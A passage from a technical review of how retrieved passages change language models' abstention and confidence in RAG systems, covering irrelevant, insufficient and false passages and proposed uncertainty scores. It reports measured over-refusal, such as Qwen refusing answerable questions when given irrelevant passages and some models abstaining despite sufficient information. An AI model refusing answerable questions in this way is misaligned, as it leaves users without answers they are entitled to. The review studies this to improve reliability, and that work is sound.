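| Llama 3.1 8B, Musique | 2.8 → 19.6 | 20.8 → 26.8 | 76.4 → 53.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 18.8 → 36.8 | 24.2 → 22.8 | 57.0 → 40.4 |
| Mistral 7B, Musique | 6.6 → 28.8 | 63.6 → 59.4 | 29.8 → 11.8 |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 32.0 → 46.6 | 60.4 → 44.2 | 7.6 → 9.2 |

Abstention fell in three of the four comparisons, but wrong answers increased in only one. On the whole, then, the passages replaced abstentions with correct answers, as intended.

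Totals like these can hide errors caused by insufficient passages. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no passage and to 66.1% with an insufficient one. The two percentages cover different questions, since the second excludes those with sufficient passages. Rashtchian and Juan don't name the question set, but the percentages fit Musique, where 277 of the 500 passages were insufficient. Even if all of Gemma's errors without a passage had been on those 277 questions, its error rate on them would have been only about 18%. So for this model, insufficient passages do seem to have turned many abstentions into errors.

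Joren and colleagues conjecture that any added text may make a model more confident, but they didn't compare confidence with and without passages. The closest test is by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, who asked small open models to state their confidence. When they added two irrelevant passages to the correct one, average confidence rose and the scores became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This supports the conjecture, but the models had the correct passage throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how stated confidence changes when a model goes from no passage to an insufficient one.

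### When irrelevant passages make models refuse

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, found the opposite effect on abstention. They tested Qwen and Llama models with about 7 billion parameters on simple factual questions, usually answerable from a single document. They first sampled each model's answers without any passages to find which questions it could answer from memory. Then they supplied ten passages, of which either one or none contained the answer. They counted a refusal as an over-refusal if the model could have answered from memory.

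Without passages, Qwen-2.5-7B never over-refused. With ten irrelevant passages, it refused 35.5% of the questions it could have answered, and adding one relevant passage brought the rate back to zero. The published rates correspond to these counts for 300 questions:

| Questions and passages | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 it could answer, no passage | 119 | 33 | 0 |
| 152 it could answer, ten irrelevant | 22 | 76 | 54 |
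| 152 it could answer, one relevant and nine irrelevant | 150 | 2 | 0 |
| 148 it couldn't answer, no passage | 1 | 139 | 8 |
| 148 it couldn't answer, ten irrelevant | 10 | 83 | 55 |
| 148 it couldn't answer, one relevant and nine irrelevant | 109 | 39 | 0 |

On the questions Qwen could answer, the irrelevant passages caused refusals and also more than doubled the number of wrong answers, from 33 to 76. On the questions it could not answer, they reduced wrong answers from 139 to 83, mostly because Qwen refused more often. Qwen refused the two groups at almost the same rate (36% and 37%), so a refusal did not indicate whether it knew the answer.

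Training a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong didn't solve this. When Qwen received ten irrelevant passages after this training, it refused 68% of the questions it should have been able to answer.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well several confidence scores matched correctness. They used the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between confidence and correctness, with a correct answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Confidence of 0.9 in a wrong answer adds 0.81 to the total before averaging, while the same confidence in a correct answer adds 0.01. These are some of the results for Llama on the English questions in RGB, a benchmark for answering from retrieved passages:

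| Confidence score | No passage | Ten irrelevant | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
| Entropy of samples | 0.126 | 0.305 | 0.030 |
| Stated confidence, one of four prompts | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Similarity between samples, one of two versions | 0.202 | 0.232 | 0.289 |

Agreement among samples became less reliable when the model was given only irrelevant passages, and much more reliable when one passage contained the answer. But all four versions of stated confidence improved with irrelevant passages, and both similarity scores did worst when one passage contained the answer. Whether irrelevant passages harm calibration therefore depends on which confidence score is used.

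A model could achieve the excellent Brier score of 0.026 even if its confidence never identified an error. If it always reported full confidence, its Brier score would equal its error rate, so it would only need to answer 97.4% of questions correctly. The evidence that agreement is informative is stronger on the Chinese questions. With one relevant passage, Qwen answered 13.7% of them incorrectly, but its Brier score was only about 0.08, compared with the 0.137 it would have scored by always reporting full confidence.

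Leaving refusals out of these scores hid most of the harm that irrelevant passages did on the Chinese questions. Agreement barely changed, going from 0.250 to 0.261. But when Zhou and colleagues included refusals in an overall Brier score for Qwen, apparently on the same questions, the score rose from 0.245 to 0.325.

### Why the experiments disagree

Instructions are probably a large part of why a model abstains when the supplied passages are unrelated to the question. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, told Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the supplied passages and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". Given three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. Without passages, and with an instruction to use its own knowledge, it answered correctly in 83.7% of runs. The runs covered only 37 different questions, mostly about well-known subjects, but such a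 uniform result suggests that the model was following the instruction and is weak evidence about its confidence.

Under that instruction, abstaining was also correct. Zhou and colleagues would count the same abstention as an over-refusal if the model knew the answer. Whoever runs the system has to decide whether the model may answer from memory, and the grading should follow that decision.

A model may not abstain at all unless the prompt explicitly tells it to. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. The prompt in Joren and colleagues' experiment never mentioned abstaining, which may help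 explain why the large models abstained so little when given passages.

The kind of passage also matters. Many of Joren and colleagues' insufficient passages contained part of the answer, which a model can use, while Fasolino's off-topic passages contained none of it. Zhou and colleagues used a search tool to pick passages that resembled the question but lacked the answer, so their passages fall somewhere in between.

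In a small study, *I Don't Know*, Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026) paired each of 30 questions with a relevant, an incomplete and an irrelevant passage, drawn mainly from Wikipedia. The incomplete passages lacked the sentences that gave the answer, and the irrelevant ones were taken at random from other questions. They tested GPT-4.1 and Mistral Small 3.1 with an ordinary prompt and with three versions of CERTA, their method for getting a model to express its uncertainty. With irrelevant passages, GPT-4.1 expressed uncertainty in 114 of 120 runs and Mistral in all 120, mostly by choosing "I don't know".

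Incomplete passages had a weaker effect on GPT-4.1. With the ordinary prompt, it answered 22 of the 30 questions confidently when the passage was relevant and 19 when it was incomplete. Mistral's count fell from 19 to 8. A model that reliably detects unrelated passages may still fail to detect that a related one is incomplete. Detecting incomplete passages matters more in practice because search tools mostly return related text.

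The study provides limited evidence about factual knowledge, though, because only six of the questions were factual, and two of those had no settled answer. The rest asked for preferences, agreement or moral judgements. "I don't know" was always a listed option, and every prompt included an instruction to answer "based solely on" the passage. The study had no condition without a passage, so the results can't show whether the irrelevant text increased abstention.

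Models also differ in how often they abstain despite having enough information. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 25.9% of such questions and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B on 12.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also been the most cautious of the large models when given sufficient passages, so this caution may be a trait of the Claude models of that period.

Newer models often abstain more when they have passages. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models on answerable and unanswerable questions, with and without retrieval:

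| Model | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Answerable questions attempted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% → 70.3% | 76.0% → 97.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0% → 33.0% | 99.9% → 99.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% → 71.3% | 97.6% → 95.1% |

With retrieval, the models declined many more of the unanswerable questions and still attempted nearly all of the answerable ones, which is close to ideal. GPT-5 mini improved on both measures. But when it could search repeatedly, it declined only 52.7% of the unanswerable questions, perhaps because more searching turned up more text that looked like an answer.

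A fixed set of passages can also make newer models too cautious. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that groups can run on their own computers. In its tests, adding retrieved documents to the prompt raised abstention from 22.6% to 74.9% for Qwen3.6 and from 4.0% to 49.8% for Qwen3.8. Both models scored lower with the documents than without them. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, ended its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions. Joren and colleagues' grading would have counted those blanks as abstentions, although a blank isn't evidence that the model recognised that it lacked information.

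No experiment so far has varied all these factors separately, so how much each contributes is unknown. A researcher could start by asking a model the same questions with no passage, an incomplete passage and an unrelated one. In the two conditions with a passage, the model would answer each question twice, once with instructions that allow it to use its memory and once with instructions to use only the supplied text. If abstentions rose only under the restrictive instructions, the passages themselves would not be the cause.

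### When there is too much text

Before these studies, a benchmark had already shown that retrieval could leave a model worse off than no passage at all. Zhu, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *FanOutQA*, collected 1,034 questions that each require at least five Wikipedia articles. The models answered them closed-book, with a tool for searching Wikipedia, and with the right articles supplied. One measure was the share of the expected answer strings that appeared in the response:

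| Model | Longest prompt, in tokens | Closed-book | With search | Right articles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 4,096 | 0.440 | 0.390 | 0.514 |
| GPT-4 | 8,096 | 0.355 | 0.315 | 0.546 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16,384 | 0.398 | 0.155 | 0.517 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32,768 | 0.470 | 0.396 | 0.576 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 128,000 | 0.460 | 0.470 | 0.628 |
| Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | 0.341 | 0.471 | 0.653 |

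Four of the six models did worse with search than from memory. When GPT-4 graded the answers instead, three did worse. Zhu and colleagues found that retrieved text filled the prompt and pushed out the question, and the models then summarised the last passage they had read. The two models that improved were those that accepted the longest prompts.

Repeating the question after each search didn't significantly help the three models tested, because it pushed other retrieved text out of the prompt. GPT-4 kept repeating searches whose results it had lost, and ran out of time on a third of the questions. This failure is probably rarer now that models accept longer prompts. When given the right articles, these older models did better than when they answered from memory. This was true even of Mistral-7B, which couldn't use the search tool at all.

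## When a wrong answer from the passage still looks certain

A model has some reason to abstain when the passage lacks the answer, but not when the passage gives a false one. If the year in the moon sentence were misprinted as 1973, the sentence would still be sufficient to answer the question, and the model could copy "December 1973" as easily as "December 1972".

Token likelihood, semantic entropy and agreement among samples measure how strongly the prompt determines the answer, not whether the text in the prompt is true. Suppose a model copies a date from the passage with probability 0.97, whatever the date is. If 90% of the passages in a collection are true, about 87% of the model's answers will be correct (0.97 × 0.9). If only half are true, about 49% will be correct. The confidence is 0.97 in both cases, so a score that is well calibrated on one collection may be badly calibrated on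 another. Within a collection, the score can't distinguish answers taken from true passages from answers taken from false ones.

### An experiment with false passages

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, compared how three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Fanar1-9b and Gemma3-12B) answered questions when given no passage, a correct passage or a false passage. The questions came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and GPT-4.1 mini wrote the false passages. Each model answered every question 15 times in each condition, and GPT-4.1 mini graded the answers. A question counted as mostly correct if more than 60% of the 15 answers were right and as mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were.

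Without a passage, the share of correct answers varied widely from question to question. It was close to 100% for many questions with a correct passage and close to zero for many with a false one. In one example, Qwen answered "Joe Biden" when asked who was president of the United States. After reading that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it answered "Oliver Trump", and its raw scores for the answer were higher than before.

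Those raw scores, called logits, are the numbers that a network assigns to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Zhou, Medina and Chawla calculated an uncertainty for each token from its K highest logits, a₁ to a_K:

uncertainty = K / [(a₁ + 1) + (a₂ + 1) + … + (a_K + 1)]

Each token's uncertainty value equals 1 / (average logit + 1), so an average logit of 19 gives 0.05 and an average of 24 gives 0.04. The lowest token values in each answer were then averaged to describe the part where the model was most certain.

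The researchers looked at the questions on which a passage had changed the outcome. When a correct passage turned mostly wrong answers into mostly correct ones, uncertainty fell, especially for Qwen and Gemma. When a false passage turned mostly correct answers into mostly wrong ones, Qwen's and Gemma's uncertainty values also became lower and less spread out, whereas a useful score would have risen. Fanar's average changed little, but its values also became less spread out. A fourth model, gpt-oss-20B, had roughly stable uncertainty on Natural Questions, which the researchers take as a sign of better calibration. A stable score is better than a falling one, but it still doesn't show that a correct answer has become wrong.

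Adding the same amount to every logit lowers this measure of uncertainty without changing any probability, so the result is weaker evidence about the spread of answers than it may seem. The results also appear only as graphs, without averages, so the size of the shifts is unclear.

The prompt matters too, because with a passage it included an instruction to answer only with facts from the sources, a rule adapted from Microsoft's documentation for building RAG systems. Without a passage, it included only a request for a concise answer. A model that repeats a planted error under that rule is following its instructions, and its low uncertainty correctly reflects how clearly the passage states the error. The experiment therefore shows what a user of an ordinary RAG system might see, but not how a model would weigh the passage against its memory if it were free to use both.

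### How often a passage overturns a known answer

*MisleadQA* (2026) reports results for six models on questions that each model had answered correctly without a passage. False passages led the models to the planted wrong answer 75% of the time, and passages that were true but didn't apply to the question did so 29% of the time. For the moon question, a true passage that doesn't apply might give the correct date of the first landing.

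OLMo-2-13B raised the second figure a lot. It chose the planted answer 73% of the time with the true but inapplicable passages, while the other five models averaged 21%. Even when OLMo had judged in a separate test that a passage didn't apply, it still chose the planted answer 62% of the time.

In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 began to fall when only a small part of the retrieved text was misleading. Some of the wrong answers were detailed explanations that closely followed the false text, so their tone didn't indicate that they were wrong.

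*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports an apparently opposite result. When Llama 2 received the wrong context on CoQA, a set of questions about short texts, its average entropy rose from 0.39 to 0.90. But the experiment created the wrong context by swapping in a different question, so the passage usually no longer contained a suitable answer. The two results are consistent if entropy depends on how clearly the prompt points to one answer, because a fluent false passage does this more clearly than a mismatched one.

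### A probe that reads the hidden states

Because direct scores can miss these errors, Zhou, Medina and Chawla also trained a probe to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer is correct. Their main version averages the hidden states of several tokens, such as those with the highest or lowest uncertainty. They compared it with three direct scores: the average log-probability of the tokens, P(True), and a score called LogTokU that combines two kinds of logit-based uncertainty. The table gives the AUROC of the best direct score in each case, followed by that of the averaged probe:

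| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9b | 0.597 → 0.734 | 0.774 → 0.765 | 0.757 → 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.642 → 0.761 | 0.774 → 0.786 | 0.664 → 0.699 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.598 → 0.733 | 0.806 → 0.818 | 0.791 → 0.786 |

The probe did better in seven of the nine comparisons. Its gains were largest on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, probably because misconceptions often lead to consistent errors, which direct scores can miss. On TriviaQA the difference was about 0.01 in either direction.

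These figures probably overstate how well the averaged probe works, because the researchers tried several ways of choosing the tokens and reported the best. A simpler probe that used only the last token did better for Qwen on all three sets. More importantly, the models answered these questions without passages, so the published scores don't test the abstract's claim that the probe captures the changes that passages cause. Given a false passage, a probe trained on closed-book answers might fail in the same way as the direct scores, rating an answer as reliable because it is easy to find.

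### Missing evidence and false evidence

An instruction to abstain might seem to offer some protection. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this on three small models, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Every prompt contained five passages, in one of four conditions:

- Supportive: all five places held passages known to go with the answer, with repeats where there weren't enough.
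- Degraded: three places held such passages, and the other two held search results that lacked the answer.
- Missing: all five passages were search results that lacked the answer.
- Misleading: one passage supported a wrong answer, and the other four lacked the correct one.

Software created the misleading passages by replacing the correct answer with something of the same type. For a question about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", it changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer". It produced an acceptable replacement for 532 of the 1,000 questions. Of 200 passages checked by hand, 13% were incoherent, including one that named the Samuel Adams Brewery as Indonesia's opponent. Leaving out the incoherent passages made little difference to the results.

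Setiawan compared five policies. Three used only a prompt. The other two also asked the model for a closed-book answer and used it as a check. These are the percentages of questions answered, averaged over the three models and two question sets:

| Policy | Answer missing | False passage | Supportive passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 6.2 | 58.2 | 91.7 |
| Abstain if the text is insufficient | 0.3 | 41.6 | 79.3 |
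| Reason about sufficiency, then decide | 0.0 | 37.8 | 78.5 |
| Compare with the closed-book answer | 0.1 | 13.3 | 33.4 |
| Check the passages against the closed-book answer | 0.2 | 14.0 | 54.7 |

When simply told to abstain if the text lacked enough information, the models almost never answered when the evidence was missing, but they answered 41.6% of the questions paired with a false passage. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason first helped only slightly. Both prompts have the models check whether the text contains enough information to answer, and a false passage passes this check even though its information is wrong.

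The problem was much worse on Natural Questions than on HotpotQA. Under the plain instruction, the models answered 43% to 74% of the questions that came with a false passage on Natural Questions, and 14% to 28% on HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions combine several facts, so a changed name may no longer fit the other facts. Setiawan suggests that the models detect this inconsistency without detecting that the statement is false.

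This study counts every answer based on a false passage as a failure, which is a demanding standard. The prompts told the models to use only the supplied text, and without passages the models answered 12% of these questions correctly. For most of the questions, then, neither the prompt nor the model's memory showed that the passage was false. A person who had never heard of Tami Lynn would also answer "Anne Archer". The study is good evidence that telling models to abstain doesn't make them detect false passages, but *MisleadQA* is better evidence that models give up correct answers they would give without a passage.

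Setiawan also concludes that false passages make models sure of their wrong answers, but the calibration figures don't establish this. Under the plain instruction, the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and correctness, rose from 0.42 with supportive passages to 0.74 with false ones. Abstaining counts as correct when the passage is false, and models tended to report low confidence when they abstained, so justified abstentions increase the error. When the evidence was missing, the policy that compares two answers had an error of 0.95, close to the worst possible, although it correctly abstained on almost every question.

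### Checking the passage against the model's memory

The two policies that use a closed-book answer had the lowest error rates with false passages. In the simpler one, the model answers once from the passages and once from memory. If it declines to answer from memory, or its confidence in that answer is below 50 out of 100, the system keeps the answer from the passages. Otherwise, the system keeps the passage answer only if the two answers share nearly all their words, and abstains if they don't.

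For Llama on Natural Questions, this check reduced the share of false passages that led to an answer from 74% to 10%. But it also made the models abstain on about half of the questions they would have answered correctly from supportive passages. The closed-book answers were usually wrong, yet the models stated an average confidence of 91 in them. Because a wrong memory also conflicts with a true passage, the check blocks many of the corrections that the passage was supplied to make.

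The check also does little when a model has no answer from memory. Phi abstained on 95% of the HotpotQA questions closed-book, and the check reduced its answers to false passages only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

The other policy uses an entailment model to check the closed-book answer against the retrieved passages, and abstains if any passage contradicts it. This kept more of the correct answers, but it can't help when the model's memory and the false passage give the same wrong answer. To see how much of the loss of correct answers came from poor memory, Setiawan replaced Llama's closed-book answers on Natural Questions with the correct ones. The system then discarded only 1.1% of the correct answers based on supportive passages, down from 30.5%, and still answered only 6.9% of the questions that came with a false passage.

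Using the correct answers isn't a practical method, since nobody has them in advance, but the result suggests that the check would discard fewer good answers for a model with a better memory. Even with the correct answers, the check discarded 58% of the good answers in the degraded condition. Setiawan suspects that the entailment model misclassified passages on related subjects as contradictions. The study didn't test any large model.

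### Why the planted answer may have a head start

*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes contextual entrainment, an effect that may contribute to these errors. A model gives a token a higher probability because it has already appeared in the prompt, whether or not it is relevant. If the sentence "Japan is in Asia" comes before "Greece is located on the continent of", the probability of "Asia" goes up. A single random word in the prompt, such as "Promotion", also becomes more likely to follow an unrelated question.

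The effect appeared in all five models tested, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The distracting tokens typically started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and these could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. For example, "Japan is in Africa" raised the score of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the score of "Asia".

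Niu and colleagues traced the effect to certain attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one position in the text to another. For questions about capital cities, they identified 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The city named in the distracting sentence ranked on average about 1,757th among the possible next tokens when the sentence was absent, and about 38th when it was present. Switching off the 36 heads moved the city back down to about 1,290th, which shows that these heads help cause the effect.

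In that test, however, the correct answer always remained the most likely. Even a hundredfold increase from 1 in 1,000 gives a probability of only 10%. The false statements were also about a different country from the one in the question, whereas a false passage in a RAG system answers the question directly. Contextual entrainment alone is therefore unlikely to overturn a well-known answer. But it may make the planted answer more likely, and the passage's meaning and the instruction to use the passage may then increase that probability further.

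Monitoring or switching off these heads wouldn't be a simple fix, because different types of fact involve different sets of heads. Switching them off might also interfere with the copying that makes a true passage useful.

### Five conditions for an uncertainty score

To judge whether a score responds sensibly to a passage, one first has to say how it should respond. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, set out five conditions, four of which they illustrate with the question "What is the name of Manchester United's stadium?" The correct answer is Old Trafford, and the wrong one in their example is Wembley Stadium. The table applies the stadium question to the fifth condition as well:

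| Case | Stadium example | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed answer: the answer stays the same and the passage supports it | The model says Old Trafford both times, and the passage names Old Trafford | Fall |
| Stubborn error: the answer stays the same and the passage contradicts it | The model says Wembley both times, but the passage names Old Trafford | Rise |
| Corrected answer: the passage contradicts the old answer and supports the new one | The model changes from Wembley to Old Trafford, as the passage says | Fall |
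| Spoiled answer: the passage supports the old answer and contradicts the new one | The model changes from Old Trafford to Wembley, although the passage names Old Trafford | Rise |
| Unrelated passage: the answer stays the same and the passage has no bearing on it | The model says Old Trafford both times, and the passage is about something else | Stay about the same |

The conditions for corrected and spoiled answers follow from the principle that a correct answer should have lower uncertainty than a wrong one. The other three conditions are intuitive. Text that supports the model's answer should make the model more certain, text that contradicts the answer should make it less certain, and irrelevant text shouldn't change its certainty.

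Soudani and colleagues tested seven uncertainty scores on Llama 2 chat and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. Two were semantic entropy and predictive entropy, which doesn't group answers by meaning. Another two were variants of these that give more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. The other three were Lin and colleagues' measures of similarity between sampled answers. The questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. The passages were either the known correct ones or those retrieved by BM25, a keyword search method, or Contriever, a neural one.

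### Which scores met which conditions

All seven scores fell significantly for corrected answers, for both models on every question set. They also fell for most confirmed answers. The main exception was predictive entropy, which rose slightly for Llama on TriviaQA when the passages came from a search tool.

When a model kept a wrong answer despite the passage, it usually looked more certain than before, or about as certain. No uncertainty score rose significantly for these stubborn errors in any setting.

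The results for spoiled answers were mostly bad. On PopQA, most scores fell, and on Natural Questions, semantic entropy fell with both search tools. But on TriviaQA, Llama's predictive entropy rose from 0.945 to 1.325 with BM25.

Soudani and colleagues ran this test twice, first by comparing the model's answers with the known correct answers, then by having an entailment model infer from the passage which answers are right, without an answer key. With the answer key, semantic entropy for Llama's spoiled answers on Natural Questions with BM25 fell from 4.899 to 4.457. With the inferred labels, it fell from 5.476 to 4.683. Both falls are statistically significant, but they are averages. For this model, question set and search tool, semantic entropy rose for 36% of the spoiled answers, as it should have.

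These values are on a different scale from the semantic entropy in the earlier worked example, which couldn't exceed 2.30 with ten samples. The version used here averages the negative logarithm of each group's total probability, without first rescaling the probabilities to add up to one.

Scores should stay the same when the passage is unrelated, but most of Llama's rose significantly on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. For Mistral on PopQA, none changed significantly, and Soudani and colleagues count this as meeting the condition, even though one of the similarity measures rose sixfold, from 0.059 to 0.362. A change that large can be insignificant only if there were few questions or the values varied a lot, so the test doesn't show that the score stayed the same.

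No score met all five conditions. Some groups were small, which makes their individual results unreliable. The percentages for Llama's stubborn errors on PopQA with the correct passage are all multiples of one seventh, so that group probably contained only seven questions.

### A score can break the conditions and still be useful

The conditions compare uncertainty with and without a passage. Someone who only ever uses a model with passages needs to know something else, namely whether wrong answers have higher uncertainty than correct ones when both come from passages. These are Llama's average semantic entropies on Natural Questions with BM25, using the answer key:

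| Case | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed answer | 4.656 | 3.933 |
| Corrected answer | 5.606 | 3.589 |
| Stubborn error | 5.626 | 4.989 |
| Spoiled answer | 4.899 | 4.457 |

Average semantic entropy fell in all four groups, so it failed the conditions for stubborn errors and spoiled answers. But with the passage, both kinds of wrong answer still had higher entropy than both kinds of correct answer. With passages retrieved by Contriever, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.67, which is better than guessing but far from perfect.

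However, the two columns aren't on a common scale. The average spoiled answer with a passage (4.457) looks more certain than the average confirmed answer without one (4.656). If a developer set a cut-off using closed-book answers and applied it to answers from passages, many wrong answers would pass. This problem applies even when the passages are true.

Some of the difference in scale may come from the prompts. The prompt limited the answer to ten tokens when it included a passage, but otherwise the instruction was just "Answer the question." Shorter answers tend to be more uniform, so the limit alone could have lowered the scores. It might also help explain why adding a random passage reduced Mistral's average semantic entropy on PopQA from 5.66 to 3.73. On TriviaQA, though, a random passage slightly raised Llama's semantic entropy. A test with matching instructions would show how much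 of the difference comes from the passage itself.

The grading may also have counted some correct answers as spoiled. The test with the answer key required an exact match, so a model that changed its answer from "Old Trafford" to "Old Trafford stadium" would be marked as going from right to wrong. Its uncertainty should fall in that case.

### What happens to the conditions when the passage is false

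Soudani and colleagues assume that the passage is factually correct and contains no contradictory information about the question. If the passage is factually wrong, the conditions can reward the wrong behaviour.

Suppose the passage falsely says that Manchester United play at Wembley, and the model changes its answer from Old Trafford to Wembley. If answers are judged by the passage alone, this change counts as a correction, because the passage contradicts the old answer and supports the new one. The model's uncertainty should then fall. If the model sensibly kept to Old Trafford, that would count as a stubborn error, and its uncertainty should rise. The falling uncertainty that Zhou, Medina and Chawla found with false passages therefore meets the conditions when answers are judged this way. Using an answer key would avoid this problem, but a working system doesn't have one.

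When passages contradict each other, the conditions don't clearly determine how uncertainty should change. If one passage names Old Trafford and another names Wembley, the text both supports and contradicts either answer. The conditions also omit some ordinary cases, including abstentions and a case Soudani and colleagues mention, in which the model changes its answer but the passage contradicts both versions. The condition for confirmed answers requires uncertainty to fall even when the model is already certain, which is impossible for a score at its minimum.

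*LLM Microscope* (2025) proposes a more modest standard for false passages. A plausible but incorrect passage may influence the answer, but it shouldn't raise confidence as much as a correct one, especially if the model can detect the inconsistency. How well a model can meet this standard depends on what it already knows.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose there are only two possible stadiums, and passages name the right one 90% of the time. If a model's memory gives Old Trafford a probability of 0.9 and the passage names Wembley, the probability of Wembley should be

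(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

The passage and the model's memory are equally reliable here, so the model should end up evenly divided between the two stadiums. If the passage had named Old Trafford, the probability of Old Trafford should have risen to about 0.99. A model that knows the subject can therefore respond very differently to a true passage and a false one. But if its memory gives each stadium a probability of 0.5, it should be 90% confident in whichever one the passage names. No score based only on that model and that passage could do better, and even the 90% figure requires other information, such as a record of how often the source has been right.

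## Building a confidence score for answers based on a passage

Low semantic entropy shows that a prompt points clearly to one answer. To judge whether that answer is correct, a confidence score also needs evidence about the passage and about how the model used it. There are four things to check:

- Sufficiency: whether the passage contains enough information to answer the question.
- Truth: whether that information is correct.
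- Support: whether the model's answer follows from the passage.
- Memory: whether the model's own knowledge agrees with the answer.

If a passage is true and supports the answer, the answer is correct, so in principle a confidence score needs only truth and support. But a working system can rarely measure truth directly. Memory helps because it provides some evidence about truth, and sufficiency helps because a model that lacks the necessary information may guess. Most published methods measure sufficiency or support and assume the passage is true.

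### A sufficiency label and the model's own confidence

Joren and colleagues combine a sufficiency label with the model's rating of its own answer. For open models, the rating is P(True), which they calculate by sampling 20 answers per question and repeatedly prompting the model to judge them. This is too expensive for commercial models, so they use a single prompt to get the two most likely answers with a probability for each, and keep the more probable one.

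The label is 1 for a sufficient passage and 0 otherwise. It comes from FLAMe, a grading model that can read only short texts, so the software splits the passage into chunks of 1,600 tokens and labels the passage sufficient if any single chunk is. FLAMe matched 88% of the hand-made labels, and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93%. Splitting probably causes some errors on questions that require several facts, because the facts may be in different chunks.

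A logistic regression, fitted to answers already marked right or wrong, turns the two numbers into a probability. With invented weights, it might be

log-odds = −1.5 + 3 × confidence + 1.2 × sufficiency

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

If the model's confidence is 0.8 and the passage is sufficient, the log-odds are 2.1 and the score is 0.89. At the same confidence with an insufficient passage, the log-odds are 0.9 and the score is 0.71. If the system answers only when the score is at least 0.8, the model needs a confidence of at least 0.56 when the passage is sufficient and at least 0.96 when it isn't.

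Suppose the passage falsely says that Manchester United play at Wembley, and the model answers "Wembley" with a confidence of 0.8. The passage is still sufficient, so the score is again 0.89. None of the formula's inputs measures whether the passage is true. If false passages were common in the training data, the regression would learn a smaller weight for sufficiency, but that would lower the scores of answers from true passages just as much.

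Joren and colleagues compared the combined score with self-rated confidence alone. On HotpotQA, using the combined score raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 27B's answers by more than 10% when the model answered only the highest-scoring questions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. On Musique, the regression gave the label a weight of zero for Gemma, so the two scores were identical. Gemma answered only 18.4% of the Musique questions correctly, and the researchers think its self-rated confidence already predicted most of the errors that could be predicted.

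The regression takes almost no compute, and a developer can change the cut-off without retraining the language model. The main weakness is the self-rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models, which most people use, gave significantly worse calibrated ratings than their base models. Liu and colleagues found average calibration errors above 0.4 for stated confidence when models were given retrieved passages. Regression can correct ratings that are consistently too high, such as 0.9 for answers that are right 60% of the time, but it can't make the rating useful if the model gives 0.9 to right and wrong answers alike.

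### Adjusting uncertainty for support

Soudani and colleagues start from an existing uncertainty score, U, and multiply it by a factor that depends on how the passage relates to the model's answers. The model answers once without the passage and once with it. Three numbers between 0 and 1 then describe how well the two answers agree (E), how well the passage supports the closed-book answer (R₁), and how well it supports the answer given with the passage (R₂). With the weights that worked best for two of their three measures of support, the formula is

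adjusted U = (1.20 − 0.05 E − 0.05 R₁ − 0.90 R₂) × U

The researchers chose the weights by trying many combinations on 300 validation questions from each question set, and the same weights worked best on all three sets. Setting each input to exactly 0 or 1 gives these factors for the four cases in which the passage bears on the answer:

| Case | E | R₁ | R₂ | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
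| Corrected answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Stubborn error | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 |
| Spoiled answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.15 |

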